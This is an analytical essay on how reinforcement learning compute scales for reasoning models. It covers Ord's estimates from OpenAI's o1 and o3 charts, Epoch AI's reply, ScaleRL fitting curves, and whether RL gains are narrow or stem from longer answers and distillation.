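When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME. One showed accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other showed it rising with inference compute, the amount the trained model used per answer. Both graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic axis covering a factor of about 100. By Ord's reading, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

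In the first chart, accuracy rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. At the RL rate, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases (60/16.5), or a factor of 4,300. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold increases and his factor of 10,000. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes a factor of about 7,000, so the two charts roughly agree.

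Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. Ord uses the rule to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, so this second comparison is not evidence for the rule.

To compare RL with pretraining, he used two earlier estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. One of them came from research on board games. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000,000 times more RL. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.

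RL was still a bargain at first, because developers started with so little of it. The table takes pretraining compute as 1 and shows what each tenfold increase in RL does to the total:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached the third row. Ord expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which RL scaling would no longer be cheap. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

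### Does a shortage of bits flatten the curve?

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits with the small amount of information in RL's rewards. But a constant shortage of information would not produce a flatter slope. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute C:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ C

If RL extracts only 1/k as much information from each unit of compute, C becomes C/k:

accuracy = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C

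The line is lower, but it has the same slope b. With k = 10,000, RL needs 10,000 times the compute to reach a given accuracy, but each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain as it would without the penalty. The slope would be flatter only if RL's information per unit of compute fell faster during training than pretraining's does.

Ord has accepted that his information argument does not have quite the right form to explain the slope, and has suggested that longer answers could explain part of it. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its run. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts with slope b, its slope against the logarithm of compute is b/2.

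This accounts for a factor of two, but Ord's comparison with pretraining implies a factor of three, because he estimates that six tenfold increases in RL match two in pretraining. Other causes could explain the rest. Verdicts carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%, and a model that keeps practising a limited set of problems increasingly learns only about those problems. Developers can reduce both effects by finding more and harder problems, so the slope may depend on how much they spend on new problems as well as on RL itself.

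### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) that the evidence on RL scaling is thin. It objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that Ord was reading slopes from a few points, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The November version of Ord's paper partly answers the first objection by reproducing a labelled version of the o1 graphs. The labels confirm that each axis covers a factor of 100 but give no absolute amounts.

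Epoch AI also argued that better methods can make the slope steeper. It cited an RL recipe called ScaleRL, whose slope was more than twice that of GRPO on comparable tests, though these tests used much less compute than o1 or o3 did. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain, which would cut Ord's headline figure from 10,000 to 100.

Ord had warned that reasoning models would stay expensive to run, because their gains depend on long answers that developers must pay for on every question. In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, but estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about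 5 million in December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Falling costs make Ord's conclusion about running costs less worrying, but they don't show that RL itself has become more efficient. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too high, because small models that learn from larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

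### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed ScaleRL and published the kind of curves that OpenAI had shown only in part. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and held out 1,000 of them. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The researchers fitted the average pass rate R with

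R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times for B = 1 and 9 times for B = 2.

In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, so it took about four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain. If OpenAI's curve for AIME ran from 0% to 100% and took 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%, its B would be about 0.3. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differed and ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was only 61%. But it supports Epoch AI's view that the o1 and o3 charts don't establish a general rate for RL.

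The largest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The run made 7,400 updates with a batch size of 2,048. If that is the number of attempts per batch, as it is in the smaller runs, the run used about 15 million verdicts, almost three times as many as R1-Zero.

The ceiling depended on the training method. With an early version of the recipe, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a much larger difference than the roughly 2 points between repeated runs of ScaleRL. Rounding errors had caused the program that generated the attempts and the program that trained on them to calculate different probabilities for the same tokens. Using 32-bit numbers added no information to the rewards, so a lack of information had not caused the lower ceiling.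 In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference for the 8-billion-weight model.

When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, accuracy improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. A developer could therefore get faster early gains by keeping answers short, but might give up some final accuracy.

Later studies are smaller or less complete. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained 54 Qwen2.5 models on 50,000 mathematics problems. The error rate on similar problems fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and larger models generally used compute more efficiently. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably with the amount of RL compute. A curve measured with one model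 at fixed settings may therefore understate the gains possible with more compute.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early part of a training curve can predict the rest. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as the first 200 updates had taken. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to update 200, but after that the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve. So a straight section like the one in OpenAI's charts gives little indication of how close performance is to its ceiling.

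In 2026, two developers reported long stretches of training in which performance rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) describes this pattern for pass@1 and pass@16 on training problems, and accuracy also rose on held-out tasks. The pass@16 result does not settle the dispute over Yue and colleagues' findings, since 16 attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up with the trained one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) reports similar growth over many thousands of updates.

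These reports show that RL was still improving large models well after Ord wrote. But he had expected another jump or two, and his reading assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each equal gain requiring the same multiple of compute. Outsiders would need to know how much compute the runs used to test his claim about compute. Meta's chart counts updates, so it doesn't show any increase in the compute used per update.

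### Has progress become narrower?

Ord also predicted that RL would make models very good at the mathematics and programming that laboratories chose to train on, but would improve them less elsewhere. His essay for Oxford AIGI notes that DeepMind's Atari programs usually got worse at learning one game after training on another, and that its Go program could not have played tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their makers. Ord expected RL to produce fewer such surprises.

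Testing this forecast requires comparing the same model before and after RL on tasks outside its RL training. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems for both. Each run had 200 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million verdicts. Both models improved at mathematics. Outside mathematics, some scores rose and others fell, and the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions on the same test.

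Training on mathematics alone can transfer to other reasoning tasks. It raised Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle Qwen had rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. However, Gemma's pass@1 on the same puzzle fell.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple model in which RL changes how often a language model uses each strategy. Suppose the base model uses strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%, and only A and C work on the training problems. In the limit, RL removes B and keeps A and C in their original ratio, so A rises to 71% and C to 29%. If the same shift carries over to other subjects, the language model improves on a task that needs C and fails on one that needs B. Which tasks benefit therefore depends on the training problems and on how often the base model uses each strategy.

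Their measurements partly fit this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of its answers after RL used a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses that strategy.

The comparison with SFT is harder to reconcile with Ord's explanation. He attributed RL's narrowness to its small amount of information, but SFT on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, with a loss on every token, damaged other abilities more widely than RL did. It made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. This suggests that training on a narrow set of problems causes narrow progress, whether the feedback is dense or sparse. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may account for some of the damage.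 SFT did not do worse than RL on every test, as Qwen scored higher after SFT on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

Results from the largest models can't settle the question. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Its RL targeted these kinds of task. The company trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. That fits Ord's view that RL produces specialists, but also shows that a developer can widen a model's abilities by running RL in more areas.

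Meta reports that Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test made up of difficult academic questions. It reached this score in a mode where several agents reason in parallel, and Meta had also rebuilt its pretraining. Even a large rise on a broad test would be compatible with Ord's forecast if it came from a better base model, or if developers had added RL problems in the same subjects.

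### What else improves between models

Longer answers account for much of the gain that developers credit to RL. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from 3.6. At the same answer length, the older model was only slightly below the newer one's trend line. Most of the newer model's advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. At Ord's rate of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that would add about 44 points.

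Some of those 44 points needed both RL and the extra inference, because the model could not use so many tokens productively before RL. Similarly, some of the gain in Runwal and colleagues' experiments needed both mid-training and RL.

The results of RL also depend on the base model. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which overtook the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth as much RL compute. If a company enlarges its base model and also does more RL, a chart that credits the whole improvement to RL will overstate what RL can do. Mid-training can also produce gains that are wrongly credited to RL. Before starting RL, Microsoft mid-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 3.55 trillion tokens, with extra science, mathematics and code. At 3 bits per token, that is more than 10 trillion bits.

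Tools give a model new information while it works. For example, a programming agent can run a test and learn from the error message what went wrong before it finishes its attempt. This feedback can contain much more information than the final reward, but it helps with only that task unless training stores something from it in the weights. Part of an agent's score therefore comes from the feedback it gets during the task.

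### One model's answers as the next model's data

Developers can also train the next model on the correct solutions that RL finds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, finding a correct solution takes 10 million tokens on average. The verdict that the solution is correct carries about 10 bits of information.

The developer saves the solution and adds it to the next model's mid-training data, where each of its 10,000 tokens is a training target. If the next model's surprise averages 0.5 bits per token, the solution provides 5,000 bits, 500 times as many as the verdict did. At three passes per token, training a model of similar size on the solution takes about 30,000 passes, while finding the solution took 10 million.

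The checker still supplied only about 10 of the 5,000 bits. The rest describe how the earlier model writes and reasons, most of which it learned in its own pretraining and earlier RL. An exact copy of that model would gain little beyond the 10 bits, since it could already have written the solution. A new model with different habits has more to learn, much of it about wording but some of it about the steps that made the solution work.

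A whole training run can produce a large amount of checked solutions. If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been correct, with an average length of 5,000 tokens, the run would have produced about 13 billion tokens of them. For comparison, *OctoThinker*'s second stage of mid-training used 20 billion tokens. Training the next model on such data raises its starting pass rate, so it can solve harder problems during its own RL, and those solutions can also become training data.

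Ord's count covers a single RL run and leaves out the use of its results to train later models. The number of verdicts limits what each run can learn from the checker, but later models can learn from what the search found at the same rate as from ordinary text. Epoch AI mentions this process as one reason that costs fall, since developers can train smaller models to imitate a leading model's reasoning, as DeepSeek did using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

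As with *OctoThinker*'s data, reusing models' outputs makes it harder to divide the credit between RL and mid-training. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 is a partial control. Microsoft used no solutions from other companies' models, tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data, and began RL on a model that had seen no examples of reasoning. MAI-Thinking-1's scores suggest that a developer can reach a high level without other companies' solutions. But Microsoft also credits self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of its earlier versions, with helping to sustain its long RL runs, so the model may have benefited from reuse during its own training.

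### What the laboratories leave out

Counting the bits of information in an RL run requires knowing the number of attempts, the possible rewards and the pass rates. DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to calculate an upper limit on the bits for R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 charts give only relative compute, Meta's chart gives only the number of updates, and xAI's chart compares RL with pretraining without giving absolute amounts.

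To calculate the limit on the information in an RL run's rewards, we would need to know the length of the attempts, which companies usually don't disclose, as well as the total compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens and then uses the same amount of compute for RL. Under the conversion that Zhang, Neubig and Yue used for their word problems, the RL run would cover about 18 trillion tokens. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model would receive 1.8 billion verdicts, about 340 times as many as R1-Zero. With agentic attempts of a million tokens, it would receive 18 million, only about three times as many as R1-Zero, so the limit would be 100 times lower.

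The type of reward adds more uncertainty, because one bit per attempt may underestimate the information in partial scores and overestimate the useful information in a flawed judge's scores.

Researchers have trained small open models with and without each stage, but OpenAI has not published comparisons that separate the effect of RL in o1, o3 and GPT-5 from the effects of changes in the base model, mid-training data and answer length. Ord's slopes therefore describe how one company's models improved on a mathematics competition, but it is unknown how much of that improvement came from the rewards.
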